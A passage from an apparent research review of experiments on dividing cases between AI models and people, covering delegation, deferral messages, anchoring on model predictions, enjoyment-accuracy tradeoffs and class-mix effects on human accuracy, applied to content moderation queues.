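Selection alone could account for the whole 17-point gap. If the people working alone got 84.5% of the delegable photographs right and 63.6% of the others, their overall accuracy would be 67.1%, which is what Hemmer and colleagues measured. That 21-point difference is quite possible, since the model was about 19 points less accurate on the delegable photographs than on the others.

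The experiment probably produced the data needed to test the fixed-human assumption directly. One photograph in six was delegable, so each person working alone would have seen about three delegable ones, giving roughly 220 judgements across the group. Comparing those judgements with the delegation groups' results would reveal a large change in behaviour, though not a small one. Hemmer and colleagues do not report this comparison. They also had the crowdworkers' labels for the same photographs, which could serve as a second baseline, though a weaker one because those workers came from a different recruitment platform.

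The gap is still useful evidence that the system had learned which cases people handle well. It learned from workers who labelled photographs without a model, and the cases it chose suited a different group of people. A platform that trains a deferral rule on old decisions depends on this kind of transfer. The experiment supports such transfer for simple pictures and a ten-minute session.

Hemmer and colleagues' system looked for photographs on which people would do better than the model, and the ones it found were easier for people than average. A typical moderation queue is filled by a confidence threshold, which selects comments on which the model has low confidence. These are often hard for people too, as in the worked example. If easy cases make people more confident and satisfied, a steady supply of hard ones may do the opposite. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect moderators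 to be happier under a confidence threshold.

### Did confidence cause the gains?

Hemmer and colleagues expected delegation by a model to work like delegation by a manager. They cited research in which employees performed better and were more satisfied when supervisors delegated work to them. They proposed that receiving cases from a model would increase people's *self-efficacy*, their belief in their ability to do a task, and that this would improve their accuracy and satisfaction.

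The hidden group's results weaken the comparison with managers. Its members didn't know about the delegation, so they had no reason to feel chosen or trusted, yet their self-efficacy was as high as that of the people who knew. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that the gains came from the change in the task, not from knowing about the delegation.

Self-efficacy could simply be a result of easier photographs. People rated their self-efficacy after finishing all 20 photographs, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I have mastered the skills necessary for the task". Someone who has just recognised most of the photographs will probably agree more strongly than someone who has struggled with a third of them.

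The researchers tested their explanation with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. It multiplies the effect of the condition on that factor by the factor's association with the outcome:

indirect effect = effect of delegation on self-efficacy × correct photographs per point of self-efficacy

After adjustment for age, attitudes and other differences between people, the delegation group rated its self-efficacy 0.75 points higher than the human-alone group did. Each point was associated with 0.62 more correct answers on the 20 photographs, so the indirect effect through self-efficacy is 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.47 correct answers. Delegation's total effect was 3.44 correct answers, so self-efficacy accounts for only about 14% of the gain, even if the analysis is right about cause and effect.

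The calculation assumes that confidence improved accuracy, but the same association would appear if accuracy improved confidence. People whose 20 photographs happened to be clearer, or who were better at the task, would also be both more confident and more accurate.

Another result suggests that confidence and accuracy were only loosely connected. Before the task, people rated their ability to handle visual problems, which the researchers used as a measure of cognitive ability. Those who rated themselves higher reported more self-efficacy and satisfaction afterwards (p < 0.001 for both) but did not label significantly more photographs correctly.

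A better test would change people's confidence without changing their photographs. Researchers could give two groups random photographs and tell only one group that a system had chosen the photographs to suit their strengths. If that group did better, the belief would have helped. Researchers could also ask about confidence before the first photograph, so that the task itself could not affect the answers.

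### What enjoyment is worth

Satisfaction also rose with delegation, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The three questions asked how much people had learned, how much they had enjoyed the task, and how satisfied they were with their own performance, so part of the increase probably reflects their higher scores on the task. In the mediation analysis, self-efficacy accounted for 0.29 of the 0.34-point adjusted increase, but people answered both sets of questions after the task, and satisfaction with one's performance is hard to separate from confidence in one's ability.

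Even so, a platform might choose to give up some accuracy so that moderators enjoy their work more. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) examined how much accuracy people would give up. Its 200 participants, all in the United States, imagined being managers who assign projects to either an AI system or an employee. For each of 63 choices, they saw the difference between the employee's and the AI's expected accuracy, from −35 to 35 points, and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more).

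The researchers fitted a logistic model where the probability of choosing the employee depends on a weighted sum of these two numbers. Dividing the weight on accuracy by the weight on enjoyment gives an *exchange rate*, the number of enjoyment points needed to make up for one point of accuracy. The average rate was 3.46. Enjoyment had more weight for projects the employee would enjoy less than usual, where the rate was 3.01, than for projects the employee would enjoy more than usual, where it was 4.05.

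Another 600 people made the same kind of choice for projects labelled low, medium or high stakes, and gave up less accuracy when the stakes were higher. The last column of the table is calculated from the exchange rates, assuming that managers have no general preference for people or AI.

| Stakes | Enjoyment points needed to offset one point of accuracy | Accuracy given up for a project the employee would enjoy 30 points more |
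|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 10.1 points |
| Medium | 4.03 | 7.4 points |
| High | 6.11 | 4.9 points |

The same idea fits into the optimal deferral rule. Instead of comparing people's accuracy q(x) directly with the model's accuracy p(x), a platform could add a bonus or penalty for enjoyment:

defer if q(x) + e(x) ÷ R ≥ p(x)

Here e(x) is how much more or less people enjoy this kind of case than their usual work, R is the exchange rate between enjoyment and accuracy, and accuracy is in percentage points. Suppose moderators get 88% of one kind of comment right and the model gets 92%, but moderators enjoy these comments 30 points more than their usual ones. With R at 3.46, the bonus is 8.7 points, which is more than the model's 4-point lead in accuracy, so the comments go to moderators. Sending 100 of them to moderators instead of the model adds 100 human decisions and an average of four errors.

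The rule can also take unpleasant work away from people. If moderators get 95% of a kind of abusive comment right and the model gets 88%, a rule based on accuracy alone would send those comments to people. If moderators dislike them by 30 points, a penalty of ten points (at the rate of 3.01) leaves them with the model, which makes seven more errors per 100. The loss of accuracy on any kind of comment can't exceed its bonus or penalty, because a larger gap in accuracy would leave the decision unchanged. The loss for the whole queue is the share of comments that are reassigned multiplied by the average gap on those comments, so if 5% are reassigned with an average gap of five points, overall accuracy falls by a quarter of a point.

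These rates come from people playing managers of imaginary employees, with no consequences for a bad choice. Participants also knew exactly how accurate and enjoyable each option would be, which a platform would have to estimate. The instructions told them that the accuracy figures already allowed for the employee's effort. Collins and colleagues point out that enjoyment can affect how well people work. If it does, counting enjoyment would reduce accuracy by less than the calculations above suggest, and might improve it. Hemmer and colleagues' results cannot show whether enjoyment has this effect, because the people with more enjoyable photographs also had easier ones.

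Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 large language models, which some organisations may use to assign work. At low stakes, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave accuracy more weight than people did, and the choices of 11 implied that no amount of enjoyment on the scale could outweigh even a five-point difference in accuracy. A platform that let a language model divide its queue would therefore need to specify how much weight to give enjoyment, or accept a weight that may differ sharply from the one its managers would choose.

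### How few experiments divide cases

There is little evidence on dividing cases between people and models compared with the research on models that give advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision.

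On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second difference was 0.23 standard deviations. Only three of the 106 experiments had a division of labour fixed in advance, and only one of those divided cases:

- Physical therapists gave feedback on a patient's movements to an AI system, which then made the assessment.
- People edited summaries that a model had written.
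- Hemmer and colleagues' model divided photographs between itself and people.

Across the three experiments, teams of people and AI outperformed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss. The meta-analysis gives the accuracy of Hemmer and colleagues' combined system as 84%, but that is people's accuracy on the delegated photographs alone. The team's accuracy was 80.0%. If Vaccaro and colleagues used 84% in their calculation, they overstated the gain from this experiment.

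The count leaves out studies that did not measure all three arrangements, but there were few such studies. Hemmer and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments in which a model passed cases to people, one of them by Fügener and colleagues, and neither model had learned what people were good at.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer synthesis with far more studies, but it adds little about deferral. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not (p = 0.031), but this category includes giving people and AI different parts of one task, such as having a person outline a report and a model write it. The comparison is also exploratory, because the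 experiments that divided work may have differed in other ways. Finally, the synthesis covers only generative AI, which excludes systems like Hemmer and colleagues' image classifier, the type most deferral research has used.

Newer experiments outside these syntheses test other forms of division. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025), 800 people assigned patients to appointment slots in a fictional hospital. The researchers used the results in a system that leaves some assignments to an algorithm and the rest to a person. The fixed-human assumption is harder to justify here than for separate comments, because the person can't use a slot that the algorithm has filled. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) examines deferred cases that mostly belong to one class, in an experiment where people sorted images of galaxies.

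## Does telling people that a model deferred change their judgement?

When a platform passes a comment to a moderator, it can show the comment alone or add a note that the model deferred, the label the model would have given, or both. Two experiments suggest that such choices affect people's accuracy, contrary to the fixed-human assumption. In one, a note about the deferral made people slightly more accurate. In the other, clinicians who saw such a note missed more of the treatments that patients needed.

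### Four messages about deferred photographs

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Wind and heat also trigger the cameras, so about seven in ten photographs contain no animal. The correct answers came from the consensus of several volunteers who had labelled the photographs earlier.

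A group of models gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal. The system deferred photographs with scores between two thresholds:

defer if θ₁ ≤ score ≤ θ₂

When the model's score fell outside this interval, its label took effect. The researchers set the thresholds by trying many pairs and looking for the highest combined accuracy of model and volunteers on past labels, while limiting how much work went to people. The interval does not have to be centred on 0.5, so it can cover the scores at which volunteers had done better than the model.

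The researchers chose a rule that deferred 1% of photographs. They estimated that it would cut people's work from 109,000 photographs a month to about 1,000, and from 302 hours to about three. On the past labels, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Dividing the photographs perfectly between them would have reached 99.4%.

The experiment used only photographs that the model had deferred. After some training, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 of them, 20 under each of four messages. The researchers picked the 80 so that the model was right about exactly half.

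| What people saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues report the first two figures, and the other two can be calculated from the averages they give for pairs of messages. Guessing would have scored 50%, so these photographs were very hard.

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.0 points on average (p < 0.001), and showing them the model's prediction lowered it by 2.4 points (p = 0.003). The two effects did not interact significantly (p = 0.377). People were therefore most accurate when they were told about the deferral but not shown the prediction.

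The gain is small in practice. The rule deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs, so raising accuracy on them by 3.5 percentage points would add about 45 correct labels. In the queue of 1,000 comments, with 200 deferred, the same increase would add seven.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the note. Each person saw all four messages, and nobody knew that the model had deferred every photograph. Someone who sees "AI model deferred" on half of the photographs may assume that the others are easier and look at them less carefully, which could account for part of the 3.5-point gap. In a real queue, the model has deferred every comment, so a note on each one would not make any of them seem harder than the rest. This may be why Hemmer and colleagues found almost no difference between people who knew that a model had chosen their photographs and people who did not.

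### Why seeing the prediction made people worse

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number or answer they have already seen. Bondi and colleagues measured it by comparing how often people agreed with the model on the same photograph with and without its prediction. Seeing the prediction raised agreement by eight points. The rise was 11.6 points where people were unsure of their answers and 4.5 points where they were confident (p = 0.014).

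The model was right on half of the photographs, but this pull hurt accuracy more than it helped. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to how often people already agreed with the model. Without seeing its prediction, people gave the same answer as the model on 69.6% of the judgements where it was right and 44.9% of those where it was wrong. A correct prediction could therefore change at most 30.4% of judgements, and a wrong one at most 55.1%.

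People gave way to the model in about one in six disagreements, whether it was right or wrong. Dividing each effect by the largest it could have been gives 17% (5.1 ÷ 30.4) for correct predictions and 16% (8.7 ÷ 55.1) for wrong ones.

This leads to a simple rule for tasks with two labels. When a person and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right. If people give way in a fixed share s of disagreements, then

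change in people's accuracy = s × (model's accuracy − people's accuracy)

where both accuracies are for the deferred cases. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.4 points for these photographs, close to the actual loss of about 1.8. It also shows a problem with displaying predictions in any deferral system. A good deferral rule sends people the cases on which they are more accurate than the model, and on those cases the change is negative. In the moderation example, people get 85% of the deferred comments right and the model would get 62%. If moderators gave way one time in six, showing them the model's label would cost 3.8 points, or about eight of the 200 comments. To benefit from the label, moderators would have to give way more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

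Using equal numbers of right and wrong predictions made the harm look larger than it would be in use. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs the rule deferred, and at that rate the same gains and losses would average out to a fall of about 0.7 points.

Telling people that the model had deferred seems to have protected them from its wrong predictions. Where the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. People who saw any of the other messages, including the one that gave both the prediction and the deferral, did about as well as guessing. People probably gave less weight to a prediction when they knew that the model had declined to act on it.

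*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests another reason why predictions can hurt people's judgement. People may treat a model's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same information as their own, a mistake called *correlation neglect*. Suppose someone starts with no opinion, sees a dark shape in the grass, and becomes 60% sure that it is an animal. A model also gives 60%, based on the same shape. The person should stay at 60%, but someone who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and becomes 69% sure. In the paper's analysis, when the person and the model rely on much of the same information, the model's advice adds little information and this mistake can make people less accurate overall.

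Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact results to hold for other data or other kinds of user. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but the messages otherwise affected them somewhat differently.

### Clinicians who know that a model has withheld its advice

In the other experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*) studied a different kind of system, a model that advises clinicians and sometimes withholds its advice. The clinicians decide every case, so the model decides none on its own. They tested whether people who know that a model has withheld its advice decide as they would without a model.

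The 259 clinicians, from hospitals in nine US states, each treated nine simulated patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing). Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions for each patient.

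All the clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 125 saw the model's score for every condition, from 0 to 100. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that where the model was likely to mislead them, they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Before continuing, this second group had to pick the correct meaning of the message from three options. The correct option was that the tool might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

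Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions. The model was correct on only 10% of these and on 91% of the rest. The table covers the conditions for which they withheld the score in the second group.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
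| Treatments given to patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions diagnosed in patients who did not have them | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Each row comes from its own statistical model, so the rows do not combine exactly.

Seeing misleading scores reduced treatment accuracy by 12 points compared with working without AI (p < 0.001). Withholding the scores reduced the loss to seven points, which was not statistically significant. However, clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 42 of every 100 treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 when they worked without AI, a statistically significant increase (p < 0.05). Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this illness.

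The rise was about the same for physicians (11 points) and for physician assistants and nurse practitioners (10 points). It differed more by experience with AI. The rate of missed treatments rose 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice and two points among the 78 who had. But those who had used one were also older and more likely to be men and physicians, and the researchers did not test any of these differences for significance because the study was too small.

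### How firm is the clinical result?

Two features of the study weaken the evidence that the deferral message caused clinicians to miss treatments.

Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting the data. Withholding scores raised accuracy from 53% to 62%, close to the 63% clinicians achieved without AI. Clinicians missed more conditions than they had without AI (46% against 39%), but this difference was not significant. The researchers reasonably emphasised treatment because it is what affects patients, but the warning about missed treatments is less secure than a result on the registered outcome would be.

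The order of the cases is a bigger problem. Every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so the comparison with no AI is also a comparison between early and late cases. Missed treatments rose in both groups, to 41% and 42%, as they would if clinicians became less thorough during the survey. Misleading scores can explain the rise in one group and the message can explain it in the other, but fatigue could explain part of both. The small rise among clinicians with AI experience is evidence against fatigue, since they would have tired too. A third group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether fatigue contributed.

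Withholding misleading scores still gave the best results overall. For the 107 other predictions, which everyone with AI could see, accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group that received deferrals. When the two kinds of condition are weighted by their numbers, overall accuracy is about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown, and 77% with misleading scores withheld. A real system would do less well because it would have to guess which of its scores were misleading, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more good ones.

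### Automation, disclosure and effort together

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a system closer to the moderation queue, because a model decided some cases and people decided the rest. Participants judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates before showing them to people.

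First, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the model's probability. From their answers, the researchers estimated V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing a probability of x. The optimal deferral rule then uses V(x) as the person's accuracy and the larger of x and 1 − x as the model's accuracy.

At x = 0.5, the model can only guess, but people were right 62% of the time, so the statement goes to a person. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed the model. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own findings. They estimate that correcting it would add 1.7 points to people's accuracy, while correcting their distrust of the model would add only 0.1.

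Then 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge every statement, without the model's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People judge every statement and see its probability | 72.3% |
| People judge every statement and see one of three broad probability levels | 72.5% |
| The model decides when confident; people judge the rest without individual probabilities | 74.7% |
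| The model decides when confident; people judge the rest and see each probability | 74.9% |

The model alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between the model and people was better than any arrangement in which people judged all of them. But once the model had judged the statements it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the others made no significant difference (p = 0.44).

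This seems to conflict with the harm that Bondi and colleagues found. The form of the message probably explains much of the difference. "No animal present" gives people an answer, while a probability of 0.55 hardly favours either answer. The fact-checkers could also look for their own evidence, whereas people judging a photograph had only the photograph.

The experiment also bears on the fixed-human assumption. When people judged every statement without the model's help, they correctly judged 64% of those with a probability between about 0.40 and 0.68. In the fourth arrangement, people received only these statements, and the model decided the rest. The results matched the researchers' prediction that accuracy would again be 64%, so there is no sign that people judged these statements differently because a model had taken the others. But each person judged only eight statements in this arrangement,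 too few to show whether habits change over weeks.

The researchers also found that people spent 44.6 seconds per statement when they judged everything and saw the probabilities. When the model decided the statements it was confident about, the average fell to 20.0 seconds, counting the model's statements as zero. People still judged about 45% of statements, so they spent roughly 44 seconds on each of those. Uncertain statements usually took longer than average, so people may have put slightly less effort into them.

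Better models leave less for people to add. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the most advanced models in mid-2026 and had web access in this analysis. They assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The best division would leave 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would beat full automation by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3.

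This experiment cannot show how people react to being told that a model deferred. The researchers gave every message as a number because their method assumes that only the probability matters, not how it is worded.

### Extra effort, or a misread message?

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the word "deferred" helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. This is a guess, as they did not analyse how long people spent on each photograph, and the fact-checking experiment gives it little support. People who saw an uncertain probability (between 0.25 and 0.75) spent about a second less on the statement than people who saw no probability, which was not a significant difference, and used outside sources slightly less often. When the probability was above 0.75, they spent seven seconds less. People made less effort when the probability was high but no more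 when it was uncertain, which fits the possibility that people in the photograph experiment took less care over the photographs without a note.

Clinicians rated the cases with withheld scores as more difficult, at 1.27 on average on a four-point scale against 1.17 without AI, but they treated these patients no better. The group that received deferrals took a median of 20 minutes for the whole survey, only one minute more than the other group.

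Jabbour and colleagues propose that clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. That would lead to fewer false diagnoses and more missed ones, and the diagnosis figures show this pattern. Compared with when clinicians worked without AI, false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%, missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, and accuracy hardly changed. However, neither change was statistically significant, and unneeded treatments did not fall. Every clinician in this group had also chosen the correct meaning of the message, although people can understand an instruction and still fall back on their first impression of a blank space.

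Their other explanation is that the scores on the screen brought some conditions to mind more easily than others. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and stop looking. This could happen only when a model gives some predictions about a case and withholds others. It could therefore affect a moderator who sees scores for spam and harassment but none for threats, though not one who answers a single question about each comment.

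A deferral can also be evidence about a case, though people may not know how to use it. About 30% of all the Serengeti photographs contained an animal, but 46% of the deferred ones did, so someone who knew only the general rate would have been too ready to call a deferred photograph empty. In the fact-checking experiment, 57% of the statements left to people were true, compared with 65% of all statements, and the researchers told people the lower figure. A platform could similarly tell moderators what share of deferred comments usually break the rules. This would give them a reasonable starting point without showing them the model's label for any particular comment.

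## Does a one-sided mix of deferred cases make people less accurate?

A moderator who does not know how many of the deferred comments break the rules may assume that about half do. Participants in the *Too Much of the Same* experiment seem to have made a similar assumption. They sorted images of galaxies into two classes and got 75% right when the images were evenly split, but only 65% or 66% when nine in ten belonged to one class. They made the extra mistakes on the more common class, whereas research on airport and cancer screening suggests the mistakes would be on the rare class.

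### Why deferral changes the mix

Training data often contain far more of one class than of the other. A classifier trained on comments that are 90% harmless learns to recognise harmless comments better than toxic ones. Moderators did not learn from those data, so they may judge both kinds about equally well. The optimal rule therefore defers a larger share of the rarer class to moderators. A confidence threshold does the same if the model has lower confidence on that class.

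Changing the class mix of the training data changed the mix of deferred cases under every deferral method the researchers tested. The usual methods don't correct for this, because the system loss counts errors without regard to class.

Deferring more of the rare class does not by itself make the deferred cases one-sided. That also depends on the queue:

toxic share of deferred comments = t × a ÷ [t × a + (1 − t) × b]

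Here t is the toxic share of the whole queue, a is the share of toxic comments that the model defers, and b is the share of acceptable comments that it defers. The table uses invented rates of 65% for a and 15% for b.

| Toxic share of the queue | Toxic share of the deferred comments |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 81% |

In the first two rows, the deferred comments are more evenly mixed than the queue. In the third, toxic comments were rare in training but make up half of the queue, as might happen when a forum attracts a wave of abuse. The deferred comments then become one-sided.

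Deferral also made the mix more even for the Serengeti photographs and the Wikipedia statements described earlier. A platform should therefore compare the deferred mix with what moderators would see without a model. If a one-sided mix lowers accuracy, deferral would make moderators more accurate in the first two rows of the table and less accurate only in the third.

### Sorting 150 galaxies

The researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who left the browser tab at most once. Including everyone hardly changed the results. Each person classified 150 galaxy images as "smooth" (the galaxy fades evenly from its centre) or "non-smooth" (it has visible structure such as spiral arms). The whole study took about ten minutes, which leaves less than four seconds per image.

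One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. All the images came from the same two pools of 135, so the groups differed in the proportions, not the kind of image. Participants were not told whether their answers were right.

| What people saw | Smooth images right | Non-smooth images right | All images right | Images people called smooth |
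|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% | about 47% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% | about 57% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% | about 40% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages. The last column shows how far people's answers were from the true mix. People called only 57% of the images smooth when 90% were, and 40% smooth when 10% were.

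The effect of the mix on accuracy depended strongly on the class (p < 0.001). The effect of the mix alone was not significant (p = 0.735), although the groups' raw averages differ by nine or ten points. This is because the statistical model weights the two classes equally, while the common class makes up nine-tenths of the raw averages. With equal weights, the groups score about 75%, 74% and 72%, because people's gains on the rare class nearly offset their losses on the common one.

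The raw average is the one that matters to a platform, because it is the accuracy on deferred cases in the team-accuracy formula. The researchers also fitted a model without the class, to look for changes over time, and in that model the effect of the mix was significant (p = 0.007). If moderators' accuracy on the 200 deferred comments in the worked example fell from 85% to 75%, the team would get 20 fewer comments right, losing about half of its 38-comment lead over people alone.

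The participants were lay people in a single short session, while professional moderators have weeks to learn what their queue usually contains. The images were also clearer than real deferred cases. The researchers dropped every image on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators had agreed, then chose by hand from the rest. No model had deferred these images. People probably rely more on their expectations when the evidence is unclear, so the effect could be larger on real deferred cases, but the experiment did not test this. The 90/10 split came from earlier work on visual search, and many sets of deferred cases will be less one-sided.

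The instructions said that a model had passed these 150 images to a person because this seemed safer or better than deciding them itself. They did not mention the mix. Every group read the same instructions, so this message cannot explain the differences between groups. It might have made people expect hard or unusual images, though, and every group read it, so we cannot tell whether the mix would have had the same effect without the message.

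### The evidence that people miss rare things

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also appears among professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested security officers on X-rays of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers went through five sets of bags, and weapons were rare in all but the fourth. They detected a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted through the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

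The most realistic test comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a three-hour laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

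The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, which would shrink the difference in accuracy. Because the researchers could not control who read which case in the clinic, they had to treat the whole practice as a single observer.

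Not every study finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, low prevalence did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. But the overall evidence is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and used signal detection theory to separate two things that accuracy mixes together:

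sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets that people report, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that they report as targets, and z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Sensitivity measures how well people tell targets from non-targets. People with a higher criterion need more evidence before they report a target.

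When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly (p = 0.265). The 1.80 is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. There is better evidence that people become more reluctant to report a target but no worse at recognising one.

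### The galaxy results go the other way

If the prevalence effect had driven the errors in the galaxy experiment, people would have missed the rare class. The researchers considered another explanation, the *test-taker's effect*, from research on multiple-choice exams. Students who have to guess after a run of the same answer tend to expect a different one. Similarly, someone who has called eight galaxies in a row smooth may doubt the run and call the ninth non-smooth. When most galaxies are smooth, this leads to mistakes on the common class.

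| | Accuracy on the rare class | Accuracy on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the prevalence effect | Lower than with an even mix | Usually higher |
| Prediction from the test-taker's effect | No lower | Lower |
| Galaxy experiment | Higher by 7 or 8 points | Lower by 10 to 13 points |

The losses on the common class were significant for both kinds of galaxy. The gain on the rare class was significant for non-smooth galaxies (p = 0.006) but not for smooth ones (p = 0.124).

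Signal detection also helps show whether people had stopped paying attention. With smooth galaxies as the target, the group averages give a sensitivity of about 1.4 for the even mix, 1.4 for the mostly smooth set and 1.2 for the mostly non-smooth set. The criterion moved much more, from about 0.1 with the even mix to 0.4 when smooth galaxies were common and −0.2 when they were rare. So people could still tell the classes apart almost as well, but mainly they gave the rare answer too readily. Accuracy also held steady over the three blocks of 50 images (p = 0.671), so tiredness within ten minutes is an unlikely cause.

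### What people learn about their answers

Feedback probably explains much of the conflict between the two lines of research. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift against rare targets was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right (p = 0.034). Such feedback shows people how rarely targets occur, and people in the galaxy experiment received none.

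Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Levari and colleagues (2018), who showed people dots on a scale from blue to purple. As the researchers gradually made blue dots rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. Levari and colleagues called this widening of a category as its members become rare *prevalence-induced concept change*. It predicts the same pattern in the galaxy data as the test-taker's effect, so it is a third possible explanation.

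Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested the role of feedback with 803 people, from novices to doctors, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. With feedback, people were more reluctant to call a lesion melanoma when 20% of the lesions were melanomas than when 50% were. Without feedback, they were slightly more willing, but not significantly so (a criterion of 0.31 against 0.34). The shifts in the galaxy experiment were roughly ten times as large, perhaps because its rare class was rarer.

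Concept change usually develops as people see more cases, after a period in which both categories were common. The galaxy groups saw the same mix throughout, and their accuracy did not drift. A simpler explanation seems to be that people expected about equal numbers of each class from the start. They had seen six examples of each beforehand, which could easily have suggested an even split.

This reading also fits the mammography result. Radiologists rarely learn at once whether they were right, but they know from years of work that cancer is rare, so knowing the mix can have much the same effect as feedback. Moderators are somewhere between the two groups. They get little feedback apart from the occasional appeal, but experienced moderators know the usual mix of cases, and a new deferral system may suddenly make that knowledge out of date.

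### Do people distrust long runs?

To look for the test-taker's effect directly, the researchers examined only the images where a person's answer differed from their answer to the previous image. They checked whether the new answer was wrong more often after a longer run of identical answers.

In the two one-sided groups, each additional identical answer before a switch lowered the odds that the switch was correct, by about 8% when most galaxies were smooth and by about 5% when most were non-smooth. In the balanced group, each additional identical answer raised the odds by about 3%. The balanced group differed significantly from both of the others (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003).

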